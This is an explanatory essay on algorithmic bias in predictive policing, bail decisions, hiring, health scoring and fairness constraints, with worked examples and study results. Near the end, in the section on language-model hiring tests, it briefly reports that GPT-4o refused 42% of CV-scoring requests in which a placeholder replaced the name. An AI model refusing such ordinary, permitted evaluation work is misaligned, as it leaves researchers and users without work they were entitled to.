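Police software can affect the crime records it later learns from. PredPol, a program that police in Los Angeles and other American cities have used, forecasts crime from the type, place and time of past crimes. Its method comes from the study of earthquakes. Each recorded crime raises the predicted risk of crime in its area, as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks, and the effect fades with time.

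In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) applied PredPol's published algorithm to drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. They used a national health survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city. Drug use appeared to be spread fairly evenly, but two areas with mostly non-White, low-income residents had about 200 times as many recorded drug arrests as other areas. The algorithm would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of White people, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups.

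According to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*, Lum was looking for statistical bias in the crime data rather than racial bias. The two are connected because, if police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, their records over-represent the people who live there. The algorithm would treat those records the same way whether the police chose the neighbourhoods out of prejudice or for some other reason.

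Lum and Isaac then simulated what would happen if extra patrols led officers to discover 20% more crime in the targeted places. As the algorithm processed these additional records, it predicted an increasing concentration of crime there. The Markup (2021) points out that the study did not use PredPol's actual predictions, so its results show how the algorithm would respond to Oakland's drug records, not what happened in any city that bought the program.

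*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains why such loops occur. Suppose one officer covers neighbourhoods A and B, and a visit to either has a 50% chance of uncovering a crime. The police have six past records from A and four from B.

1. Each morning the officer chooses a neighbourhood by lot, in proportion to the records, and so has a 60% chance of going to A.
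2. At that rate, 100 days would add about 30 records from A and 20 from B.
3. The records would still be split 60 to 40, so the officer would continue to favour A.

More data doesn't correct the initial imbalance. The officer's choices eventually settle at a fixed split, which depends on chance and the starting records. B, which starts with four of the ten records, has about a one in four chance of ending up with most of the visits. The true crime rates, which are equal, have no effect on the final split.

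If the crime rates in two neighbourhoods differ slightly, the one with the higher rate eventually gets all the visits. Suppose a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% in B, and the officer starts by dividing visits equally. A then supplies 47.6% of the new records, which matches its share of the crime. But when the officer reduces A's share of visits to 47.6%, its share of new records falls to about 45%, and it keeps falling towards zero as the process repeats.

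Ensign and colleagues proved that this is certain to happen, but their proof gives no upper bound on how long it takes. If each neighbourhood started with ten records and the records grew at their average rates, A would still get about a quarter of the visits after a million records. The process is faster when the rates differ more or when the program stops using old records, as PredPol does.

Ensign and colleagues ran a simulation with forgetting on two areas of Oakland, the one with the most records (609) and a randomly chosen one with seven. Their estimated daily drug offences were much closer, at 3.69 and 2.36. Splitting an officer's time in proportion to those offences would send the officer to the first area 61% of the time, but the simulation ended up sending the officer there every time.

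### What breaks the loop

Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop, because people can call the police whether or not an officer is nearby, but some distortion remains. Between Oakland's two areas with the most records, a proportional split would give the first 56.7% of the visits. The equations of Ensign and colleagues give it about 60% if reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, and 100% if only discovered crimes count.

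This calculation assumes that people everywhere report the same share of crimes. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier simulations of Bogotá in which districts with low reporting rates got fewer predicted hot spots than their level of crime justified. This can happen without any police officer being prejudiced, though distrust of the police could be one reason people don't report crimes.

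Ensign and colleagues' remedy is to discard records of discovered crimes more often in places that the police visit more often. Suppose the officer spends 900 days in neighbourhood A and 100 in B, and uncovers a crime on about half the days in each. The officer will record about 450 crimes in A and 50 in B. If each record from A has a 10% chance of being kept and each record from B has a 90% chance, about 45 remain from each. This filter changes only the data, so a police force can use it without access to the program's code. In simulations, it brought both the simple model and PredPol's algorithm close to the correct split.

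The filter corrects a sampling bias but not bias in the records themselves. If officers in A write up offences that they would ignore in B, the remaining records will still overstate A's crime. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail when discovered and reported crimes don't match the true rates.

### Field and simulation evidence on patrols

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed a randomized trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Brantingham and Mohler were co-founders of PredPol. Each day, officers received a map of 20 small areas to patrol, without knowing whether a predictive policing algorithm or a human crime analyst had chosen them.

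The ethnic mix of the people arrested did not differ significantly between days when officers were sent to areas chosen by the algorithm and days when they were sent to areas chosen by analysts. Officers made about twice as many arrests inside the algorithm's areas as inside the analysts', but more crime occurred in the algorithm's areas. Arrests per crime were similar in two police divisions and lower with the algorithm in the third.

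This is evidence that the algorithm did not immediately make arrests more unequal. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show the arrests were fair, because the analysts' maps could have been equally skewed. The algorithm also used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which depend much less on where officers patrol than drug arrests do. Since the two kinds of map alternated at random within each division, arrests or reports that resulted from one could influence the other. A trial of the feedback loop would have to keep whole districts on one method for months.

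In recent simulations of Baltimore, Semsar and colleagues compared predictive policing with the method it replaces, hot-spot policing, which is older and simpler and sends officers to places with many past crimes. Hot-spot policing had a similar feedback problem. Over 300 simulated days, predictive policing was more accurate and on average less biased, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period.

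In some simulations, PredPol's algorithm and the hot-spot method sent a growing share of officers to White neighbourhoods. A feedback loop strengthens whatever imbalance the records contain, and in a different city or with different crimes, that imbalance may not disadvantage the group people expect.

### Comparing an algorithm with bail judges

When a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have come back to court. This problem, called selective labels, makes it hard to tell whether an algorithm would decide better than the judge. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used differences between judges to address this problem. They studied records of more than 750,000 defendants in New York City, where courts assign cases to judges more or less at random.

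Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss a court date, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 do. The researchers let the algorithm choose ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, so that it also releases 80. If seven of those ten missed court, only 11 of the remaining 80 did, and the algorithm has done better than the strict judge. Every outcome in this comparison is known because the algorithm chooses only among people the lenient judge released.

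The method can't show what would happen if the algorithm released people whom even lenient judges had jailed, so the researchers assumed that jailed defendants would behave like released defendants with similar records. They then checked how wrong this assumption could be before their conclusions changed. They estimated that the algorithm could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed court dates. They also found that it could achieve gains while reducing racial disparities in jailing. These estimates come from simulated policies, and real judges might not follow the algorithm.

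An algorithm can outperform judges and still treat groups unequally. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) asked whether an algorithm would recommend release equally often for Black and White defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct before trial. Selective labels again make this comparison difficult, because it requires knowing how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

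Their solution also uses the differences between judges. Suppose that, among Black defendants, 20% of those released commit misconduct when the judge releases 70% of them, and 24% when the judge releases 90%. Extending the line gives an estimate of 26% for a judge who releases everyone, and therefore for the whole group. The researchers did this for each race and used a similar extrapolation to estimate how closely the algorithm's recommendations tracked misconduct. The results depend on the pattern continuing beyond the most lenient judges.

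"Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms" estimates that an algorithm for pretrial release decisions in New York City would recommend release 8 percentage points more often for White defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This difference accounted for 77% of the total racial gap in the algorithm's recommendations, although race was not in the training data. "Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions," by the same researchers, attributes about two thirds of the racial gap in New York City judges' release rates to unequal treatment of defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The two figures are shares of different gaps, so they don't show that the algorithm was worse than the judges.

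Arnold and colleagues call the difference discrimination, but it need not come from prejudice. As in the earlier hiring example, a gap can appear among people with the same true outcome even when the labels are accurate and nobody is prejudiced.

### Learning from inconsistent recruiters

The New York study also found that a model trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges. A likely reason is that judges are inconsistent. They react to things that don't predict behaviour, and a model that learns their general pattern leaves out most of these reactions.

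Bo Cowgill makes a related argument about hiring in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (2018). Recruiters who are prejudiced but inconsistent will sometimes interview people they would usually reject, and a model can learn from how those interviews turn out.

Suppose a company's recruiters interview all 200 applicants from famous universities. They also interview 20 of the 200 applicants from other universities, chosen at random because some days are less busy. Eighty of the first group pass the interview (40%), as do ten of the second (50%). A model trained on these results will learn that the second group is at least as good, even though the recruiters rejected 90% of it without an interview. If they had consistently rejected everyone in the second group this way, the model would have had no interview results for that group to learn from.

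Noise helps here because it makes the 20 people a random sample of their group, unlike the hand-picked hires in Rambachan and Roth's model. Cowgill's argument also holds only if the interviewers judge fairly. If they shared the recruiters' prejudice, a model trained on their labels would learn it.

Cowgill ran a field experiment on hiring at a technology company that used a machine learning model to rate job applicants. The experiment randomly assigned applicants the model rated highly enough to either an automatic interview or the usual human screening. The interviewers did not know which applicants the model had chosen. The model's candidates were 14% more likely to pass the interview and get an offer, and 18% more likely to accept one. They were also more productive once hired.

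Most of the gain came from unconventional applicants, such as those without referrals or degrees from elite universities. Past recruiters had judged these applicants harshly and inconsistently, as the theory requires. This is good evidence that a model can correct some of the prejudice in its training data, but weaker evidence that it can correct prejudice about race or sex, because the interviewers may share the recruiters' views on those.

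In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers. But human recruiters made all the hiring decisions, so the trial tested how well the AI gathered information about applicants, not whether a trained model would select them fairly.

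### When people can overrule the model

Courts and hospitals usually let a person make the final decision, partly in the hope of catching a model's mistakes. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they did so, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random choices. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm, so a few judges knew something useful that the algorithm didn't take into account.

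Doctors in the care programme that ranked patients by cost could also look at each patient's records, but they corrected little of the algorithm's error. Obermeyer and colleagues found that 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. Choosing patients at random within each band of scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference could be due to chance. Choosing those with the worst predicted health within each band would have produced 26.9%.

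Human discretion can also bring back a disparity that the model's advice would have reduced. Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) examined a Kentucky law that made release without a cash payment the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Judges overrode this default more often for Black defendants than for White defendants with the same moderate risk level. Some overrides may have reflected information that the score left out.

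*On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows that a biased decision-maker can reverse the usual effect of hiding group membership from a model. Suppose a manager expects applicants from group A to score 70 on a test and applicants from group B to score 50, when both groups actually average 60. A model that ignores group membership reports an average of 60 for everyone. This matches the overall average the manager expected, so the manager still believes in the 20-point gap. A model that reports a separate average of 60 for each group contradicts the manager's belief. If the manager then moves halfway towards the reported averages, the expected scores become 65 and 55, and the gap shrinks to ten points.

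Gillis and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people estimated strangers' scores on a maths test from their age, sex and education. The participants saw the average score of similar test-takers, calculated either for men and women together or for each sex separately. Women had done better on the test. With the combined averages, participants estimated lower scores for women than for men overall, while with the separate averages the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

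The preliminary results suggest that participants misjudged how education relates to maths scores differently for men and women, rather than being simply prejudiced. They did not generally rate women below men with similar profiles. The separate averages corrected the misjudgment, which a developer who studied only the model's predictions would have missed.

### Tracing a disparity to its cause

Most field trials change the tool that makes or advises on a decision. They can show what happens when a police force or an employer adopts the tool, but a difference between groups may have begun long before then. The supermarket study is unusual because the work schedules varied the workers' exposure to prejudice itself, so Glover and colleagues could measure its effect on performance instead of inferring it from a difference between groups.

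In the health study, changing the label showed that predicting cost produced the disparity in scores, but it could not show why hospitals spent less on Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues mention poverty, transport, work and childcare, distrust of doctors, and doctors' prejudice as possible reasons. They also cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Patients who saw a Black doctor accepted significantly more of the recommended preventive care.

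That trial is good evidence that something about the meeting between doctor and patient affects how much care Black patients receive. It could be prejudice, trust or communication, and the trial can't be used to determine how much each contributed to the $1,801 difference. A hospital would need to know this to close the gap in care, but the manufacturer could improve the scores without knowing it because a measure of illness was available.

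## Proofs and tests of fairness interventions

The health-risk algorithm's manufacturer could switch to a better label, but a company whose managers wrote prejudiced reviews rarely has a fairer set to use instead. Its developers can still add a fairness constraint, give some records more weight, collect more data or hide group membership. Any of these can help when a disparity has one cause and do harm when it has another.

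### Wrong labels

Blum and Stangl worked out how much mislabelling makes a model reject a whole group. They also proved that an equal-opportunity constraint can recover the best classifier from the same prejudiced data. In the earlier example, a prejudiced reviewer records half of group B's successes as failures. Here there is also a group A, whose records are correct. Each group has 100 promising applicants, of whom 90 would succeed, and 100 unpromising ones, of whom 10 would.

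| Applicants | Recorded successes | Recorded failures |
|---|---|---|
| A, promising | 90 | 10 |
| A, unpromising | 10 | 90 |
| B, promising | 45 | 55 |
| B, unpromising | 5 | 95 |

Without a constraint, the model that best fits these records accepts A's promising applicants and nobody from B. It contradicts 70 records, while accepting the promising applicants from both groups would contradict 80.

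Equal opportunity requires the model to accept the same share of recorded successes from each group. The model can therefore reject all of B only if it also rejects all of A, which would contradict 150 records. Accepting the promising applicants from both groups meets the constraint, because it accepts 90 of A's 100 recorded successes and 45 of B's 50, or 90% of each. This rule contradicts fewer records than any other rule that meets the constraint, so the company learns the same rule it would have learned from correct records.

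The general proof follows the same reasoning. The reviewer's errors fall on B's successes at random, so the best rule accepts the same share of the successes that remain, and the constraint still permits it. Blum and Stangl show that any other permitted rule can be improved until it is a mixture of the best rule with either accepting everyone or rejecting everyone. The error on the records changes linearly along such a mixture, so it is lowest at one end. The best rule therefore has the lowest error of any permitted rule, as long as it fits the records better than accepting everyone or rejecting everyone does.

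Let *r* be group B's share of all applicants. As before, *n* is the best rule's error rate and *v* the share of B's successes that the reviewer mislabels, while *β*₊ and *β*₋ are the shares of B's successes and failures that stay in the data. The best rule beats rejecting everyone if

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2*n*) + *r*[(1 − *n*)(1 − 2*v*)*β*₊ − *nβ*₋] > 0,

and it beats accepting everyone if

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2*n*) + *r*[(1 − *n*)*β*₋ − *n*(1 − 2*v*)*β*₊] > 0.

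Both conditions hold, however severe the prejudice, if B makes up at most a quarter of applicants and *n* is below a third, or if B makes up at most a third and *n* is below a quarter. The theorem works best when B is small because the larger group's correct records then dominate the calculation. In the example, where B makes up half of the applicants, the constraint raises the tipping point from 44% to 89% of B's successes mislabelled.

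The theorem also keeps the assumptions behind the tipping points, including equal base rates, equal noise, random mislabelling within B and unlimited data.

### Why closely related remedies differ

Equalized odds requires everything equal opportunity does, and also requires the model to accept the same share of recorded failures from each group. When labels are wrong, this added requirement rules out the best classifier. In the example, the best classifier accepts 10 of A's 100 recorded failures and 55 of B's 150. B's share is higher because 45 of those 55 people are really successes whom the reviewer mislabelled, and equalized odds counts the reviewer's errors as the model's.

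If some of B's successes are instead missing from the data at random, equalized odds works as well as equal opportunity. The best rule still accepts the same share of B's remaining successes, and B's failures are unaffected.

Reweighting gives some records more influence on training. In the example, half of A's records show a success but only a quarter of B's do, so the developer would count each recorded success in B three times to raise B's share to half. B's promising applicants would then have the equivalent of 135 successes and 55 failures, and its unpromising applicants 15 and 95, so the model would learn to accept only the promising ones. The table shows which methods recover the best rule in Blum and Stangl's model. The two constraints do so only when conditions like the inequalities above hold.

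| Method | B's successes mislabelled | B's successes missing | Both, and failures may be missing too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equalized odds | No | Yes | No |
| Reweighting | Yes | Yes | No |

Reweighting fails in the last column because the effects of wrong labels and missing records on B's overall success rate can cancel out, leaving the developer no gap to correct.

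Blum and Stangl conclude that demographic parity fails in all three cases. They are right when people are missing from the data. If half of B's successes are missing and there is no noise, only a third of B's remaining records belong to promising applicants, compared with half of A's. A rule that accepts equal shares of both groups must then accept unpromising people from B or reject promising ones from A. But mislabelling alone does not change how many people are promising. Demographic parity therefore works in the example above too, because the best rule accepts half of each group and fits the records best of all the rules that satisfy demographic parity.

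Developers often choose weights with a standard formula, which Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, illustrate with data adapted from a fire department's promotion exam:

weight = share in the group × share with the label / share with both.

In the example, five of the seven White candidates and one of the three Hispanic candidates are promoted. The promoted Hispanic candidate gets a weight of 0.3 × 0.6 / 0.1 = 1.8, and each promoted White candidate gets 0.84. After weighting, the promotion rate is 60% in both groups. The weights correct the records if prejudice produced the original gap, but they would introduce a statistical bias if the gap reflected a real difference in preparation.

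### When base rates differ

Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, used artificial data to test the case where successes are missing. They generated people with three features, deleted some of the minority's successes, trained a model with an equalized-odds constraint, and measured how often its decisions matched those of the best classifier. The minority made up 20% of the data, and the best classifier misclassified 40% of people.

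When the theorem's assumptions held, the constrained model matched the best classifier on 84% of new cases after training on 300 examples, 94% after 3,000 and 98% after 30,000. With 300 examples and nine tenths of the minority's successes deleted, it matched on only about 64% of minority cases. With 3,000 examples, an ordinary model did better than the constrained one if at most a fifth of the minority's successes were deleted. The researchers conclude that many practical data sets are too small for the theorem to be useful. However, 40% noise is severe, and a task with clearer signals would probably need less data.

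Unequal base rates cause a more basic problem. Suppose 160 of A's 200 applicants are promising and 100 of B's 200 are, with the same 40% noise. The best rule accepts the promising applicants. Group A has 96 successes among them and 16 among the rest, so the rule accepts 86% of A's successes. Group B has 60 and 40, so the rule accepts 60% of B's. The best rule therefore violates equal opportunity even on perfect records, and training with that constraint can't recover it. With no noise the problem would disappear, because the best rule would accept every success in both groups.

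In the sandbox, 80% of the majority and 50% of the minority were promising. The constrained model matched the best classifier on only 42% of the minority, while a model that accepted everyone in the minority would have matched it on 50%.

A developer therefore has to decide whether the true base rates are equal before using the theorem, and can't determine this from the prejudiced records. Blum and Stangl point to offences that different groups commit at similar rates, although police arrest members of those groups at very different rates. Surveys offer outside evidence about such offences, but an employer with one set of reviews may have no outside evidence.

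### Which criteria survive errors in the data

A constrained model may satisfy its fairness criterion on the training records but violate it when the company applies it to real people. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, worked out when this happens. In their model, a firm scores each applicant and accepts those above a cutoff, which can differ between groups. The firm chooses the most profitable cutoffs that satisfy the constraint on its flawed data. The table shows whether the criterion still holds on correct data.

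| Error in the data | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Equal acceptance of unqualified people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people in B labelled unqualified | Holds | Holds | Breaks |
| Unqualified people in A labelled qualified | Holds | Generally breaks | Holds |
| Scores of B's qualified people too low | Breaks | Breaks in the simulation | Holds |

The pattern depends on which numbers the error changes. If a reviewer randomly labels some of B's qualified people unqualified, those still labeled qualified have typical scores for qualified people, so the firm measures equal opportunity correctly. But the group labeled unqualified now includes qualified people, so the firm mismeasures the acceptance rate for unqualified people. Demographic parity does not use labels, so wrong labels can't make the firm mismeasure it.

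Decisions can get worse even when a fairness criterion is met. Wrong labels make group B's applicants look riskier, so the firm wants to accept fewer of them, and the fairness constraint makes it accept fewer people from group A as well. Liao and Naghizadeh proved that the cutoffs rise for both groups. Blum and Stangl's result differs because their applicants fall into two clearly separated types. With a continuous range of scores, someone is always near the cutoff, and a small change in apparent risk can change whether they are accepted.

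The constraint can still prevent a worse outcome. In tests with American credit scores, Liao and Naghizadeh treated the recorded repayment rates as true, then lowered the rates for Black borrowers to imitate prejudiced labels. Even when this distortion was fairly small, the most profitable unconstrained rule rejected every Black applicant, while none of the constrained rules did. Under mild conditions, equal opportunity also moved B's cutoff less than demographic parity did, which makes it the safer choice for this error.

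Neither criterion helps when the label measures the wrong thing for one group, as when cost is used as a proxy for medical need. Akpinar and colleagues point out that equalizing error rates in predicting cost can leave the selected minority patients sicker than the other selected patients, while the hospital's fairness report shows no gap.

### Missing people

Blum and Stangl assume that the people missing from the data are a random subset of group B's successes. Managers usually don't select people at random, and this can make a fairness constraint ineffective. In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018), Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou studied models that satisfy a fairness criterion among the people an earlier decision-maker selected but not in the whole population.

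The manager in the earlier example requires a test score of 60 from A but 80 from B. Suppose 100 applicants in each group would perform well, 50 with scores between 60 and 79 and 50 with scores of 80 or more. The developer wants a model that accepts half of the good performers in each group. A cutoff of 80 does this for A. In B, all 50 good performers on record scored at least 80, so the developer needs a higher cutoff, say 90, to accept 25 of them.

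The records now show 50% in both groups. But among all applicants, the model would accept 50 of A's 100 good performers and only 25 of B's. Because the manager held B to a higher bar, the adjusted model does too. Kallus and Zhou proved that, under certain conditions, the remaining unfairness harms the same group as the original prejudice did.

This is consistent with bias reversal. A model that predicts success may overrate B, but equalizing acceptance rates among past hires can remove B's advantage and leave B worse off than A.

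Kallus and Zhou showed that developers can correct the fairness measurements by reweighting if they have data on the whole population and the recorded features explain who was selected. A developer might give more weight to B's hires with moderate scores so that they also represent similar people whom the manager rejected. In the example, the manager hired nobody from B with a moderate score, so there is no one to reweight. The company would have to hire some of these applicants to see how they do.

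### A learner that serves the majority

When the labels are correct but the model fits the majority better, the minority's data may contain too little information for any fairness constraint to help. Akpinar and colleagues deleted minority members at random, regardless of label. After modest deletions, the constrained model still agreed with the best classifier on more than 90% of the minority. When they deleted 99%, leaving about 60 minority members among more than 24,000 training examples, agreement fell to 69%. In another test, they blanked out one of the three features for the whole minority, and average agreement fell to 64%.

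A constraint could equalize the groups' errors here only by causing the model to make more mistakes about the majority. More examples would help in the first case, and better measurements would help in the second. Removing weak features helps when a model gives them too much weight.

Reweighting can help if training has produced one of several rules that fit the data about equally well. Saini and colleagues draw two boundaries through the same set of job applicants. Both have the same overall accuracy, but one is more accurate for one group than for the other, while the second is equally accurate for both groups. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would have no reason to prefer the fairer boundary.

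A *genetic algorithm* searched for better weights by trying random sets, keeping the most successful, and combining and altering them to make new ones. Each set had one weight for every combination of group and label. On eleven public data sets, the search often found better compromises between accuracy and fairness than the standard formula or equal weights did. It worked best when the goal was demographic parity and less well when the goal was to equalize missed positive cases.

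### Accurate data from an unjust world

If a bank correctly predicts that a minority made poorer by discrimination will repay less often, a fairness constraint has no statistical error to remove. Requiring demographic parity is then a decision to distribute loans differently, and it leaves someone worse off. If 50% of group A and 40% of group B would repay, the two groups' error rates under demographic parity must add up to at least 10 percentage points, even with perfect information. The bank could approve 50% of each group, in which case 10% of B would get loans they would not repay, or approve 40% of each, in which case 10% of A would be refused loans they would have repaid.

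Those mistakes may be worth making, because a loan that helps someone start a business could reduce the gap in later years. But a loan that ends in default could leave the borrower worse off. Which outcome is more likely depends on the borrowers and the loan terms, which the fairness criterion doesn't take into account. Equal opportunity allows perfect prediction, but perfect prediction would leave a 10-point difference between the groups in the share of people who get a loan.

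### Hiding and erasing group membership

Hiding group membership helps most when the labels reflect prejudice based on group membership itself and the other features describe people's qualifications well, as in the admissions experiment. It does harm when another feature means different things for different groups, as with the test that underestimates members of B by ten points.

Many developers try to erase group information from a network's *representation*, the list of numbers it computes from an input before making a prediction. *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) shows that complete erasure makes the representations, and therefore the predictions, follow the same distribution in every group. This guarantees demographic parity, but also unequal errors when a disease is more common in one group.

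Suppose 40 of 100 patients in group A and 20 of 100 in group B have a disease, and a model with group information erased flags the 30 sickest patients in each group. It misses 10 of the 40 sick patients in A. In B, it finds all 20 but also flags 10 patients who don't have the disease. A model that kept the group information might have avoided both errors.

The researchers compared complete erasure with a milder method that makes the groups alike only among people with the same outcome, so that sick patients in A look like sick patients in B. They tested both methods on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks, after removing half of the positive cases from the group that had fewer. The table gives results for four of the seven tasks. The gap is the difference in error rates between groups, and the ranking score is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random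 negative one.

| Task | Gap: ordinary model | Gap: erased overall | Gap: erased within outcomes | Ranking score, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, US census | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.89, 0.79, 0.86 |
| Dutch census | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.90, 0.71, 0.89 |
| COMPAS | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.71, 0.64, 0.69 |
| Fluid in the lungs, X-ray | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.84, 0.83, 0.83 |

Overall erasure widened the gap on four of the five tables of records but narrowed it on COMPAS and on both X-ray tasks, so it does not always create new bias in practice. The gap may have narrowed on the X-ray tasks because the erasure was incomplete. The ordinary network's representation revealed patients' sex almost perfectly, and even the strongest method removed only part of that information. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies reported benefits from erasure because their methods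 had also failed to erase everything.

Erasing within outcomes was usually better on both measures, though on a data set about crime in American communities it widened the gap as much as overall erasure did. Erasing within outcomes can also hide medically important differences. If the sick patients in A tend to have a more severe form of the disease, making them look like the sick patients in B gives people with different needs the same representation. The scores are also less well calibrated for each group.

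A model can satisfy this kind of invariance and still treat similar people differently. To produce identical representations for two unlike groups, a network may have to shift the representation of a patient from group A one way and that of a patient with the same symptoms from group B the other way. Doing so requires information about group membership, which the method is meant to stop the network from using.

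### What fairness costs on prejudiced and true labels

Developers usually judge a fairness constraint by how much accuracy the model loses on recorded labels. If the labels reflect prejudice, an improvement can look like a loss of accuracy. In the example with the prejudiced reviewer, the constrained model matches fewer recorded labels than the unconstrained one but makes only a third as many real mistakes.

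| Model | Records contradicted, of 400 | Real mistakes, of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 70 | 120 |
| Equal opportunity | 80 | 40 |

In *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), Michael Wick, Swetasudha Panda and Jean-Baptiste Tristan criticized researchers for acknowledging prejudice in labels when they design a fair model but overlooking it when they test the model on the same kind of labels. In simulations where they controlled the amount of prejudice, the conflict between fairness and accuracy disappeared once they measured accuracy on the true labels, and the two sometimes improved together. Liao and Naghizadeh similarly found that, on census and German credit data, fairness-constrained models trained on altered labels could be more accurate on the original labels than an unconstrained model.

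This argument works only if the true labels satisfy the constraint better than the recorded ones do. When the labels are accurate and base rates differ between groups, demographic parity reduces accuracy.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, apply the argument to COMPAS, a risk score used in courts. They say police arrest Black people more readily than White people for the same conduct, and cite figures in which Black people make up 29% of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users. They conclude that losing accuracy in predicting arrests need not mean losing accuracy in predicting crime.

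They also report that common models exaggerate the prejudice in their data. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high COMPAS score, and 2.66 times as likely to have a high prediction from a regression trained on the data. However, the regression was trained to predict the COMPAS score itself, so its result is evidence of amplification but not of how COMPAS treats the prejudice in arrest records.

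In Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's fairness experiment, a demographic-parity constraint reduced accuracy from 76% to 53% for Black people and from 82% to 78% for everyone else. They then compared the model's predictions with later arrests. They use "positive" to mean high risk in one place and low risk in another, but the second meaning fits their counts. If that is the meaning, the constrained model rated about 98% of Black people and 99% of others as low risk. Of the 262 Black people who were later arrested again, it rated 12 as high risk, while the unconstrained model rated 155 as high risk.

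A model that gives almost everyone the same prediction satisfies demographic parity, but its predictions carry almost no information. Prejudice in the arrest data doesn't excuse this, because the predictions would be just as uninformative about actual offending. There may be good reasons to release nearly everyone, but doing so doesn't require a model.

The results with equalized odds are more encouraging. Accuracy fell from 74% to 69% for Black people and rose from 80% to 82% for everyone else. This constraint reduced accuracy far less than the first and left a model that still distinguished between people, although the article calls the two sets of results equivalent.

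Cofone and Khern-am-nuai are right that arrest data can't establish how much a fairness constraint reduces public safety. For the same reason, the data can't show that there is no reduction. Showing that would take a measure of offending that doesn't depend on the police, such as a survey, and the article has none for these defendants. The article also cites Emily Black and colleagues, who argue that a prediction problem almost always has several equally accurate models, some with smaller disparities than others. That is a better reason to expect that disparities can be reduced with little loss of accuracy, although a large reduction may still make predictions less accurate.

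The article's mortgage example has a similar weakness. In an earlier study, a constraint raised the number of Black applicants a model approved from 4,722 to 12,494, and false positives rose by 362%. The label was a past lender's decision, so a "false positive" is an applicant the model approved but a lender had refused. Some of these applicants would have repaid, but it is impossible to tell how many without repayment records.

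### Legal limits on using group data

Most of these corrections require data on group membership, and several use it to treat people differently. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary and with safeguards such as deleting the data afterwards. American law allows less in hiring. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cutoffs, because of race or sex, which would seem to rule out many ways of achieving equalized odds. In 2009, in the case behind Saini's example, the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for discarding the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of the successful candidates' race. The law is less settled on using group data to train a model that isn't given group membership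 when it makes predictions. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that removing a disparity that the model itself added is not affirmative action, but that is their interpretation.

### Prompts and internal edits in language models

Users of a commercial language model usually can't retrain it, so many employers tell it to ignore sex or race. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested such an instruction in Japanese. They converted 60 American CVs to the standard Japanese format and had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, score each one from 1 to 10 under twelve male and twelve female names. Women's names raised the overall score by 0.16 points on average.

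The researchers then told the models, in Japanese, to ignore the candidate's name and sex completely and not to guess sex from the name. The advantage for women fell only to 0.14 points, a change that could be due to chance. The researchers tried only one wording, so a different instruction might work better.

Removing the names almost eliminated the gap, which was inevitable because the male and female versions of each CV differed only in the name. Real CVs contain other clues to gender, such as hobbies or a women's college, and Hoffstedde and colleagues cite evidence that these can affect a model's decisions after the names are removed. GPT-4o also refused 42% of the requests in which a placeholder replaced the name.

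Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tried editing the models internally in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They found that instructions against bias worked in simple tests but often failed when the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company or a demand to be highly selective. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

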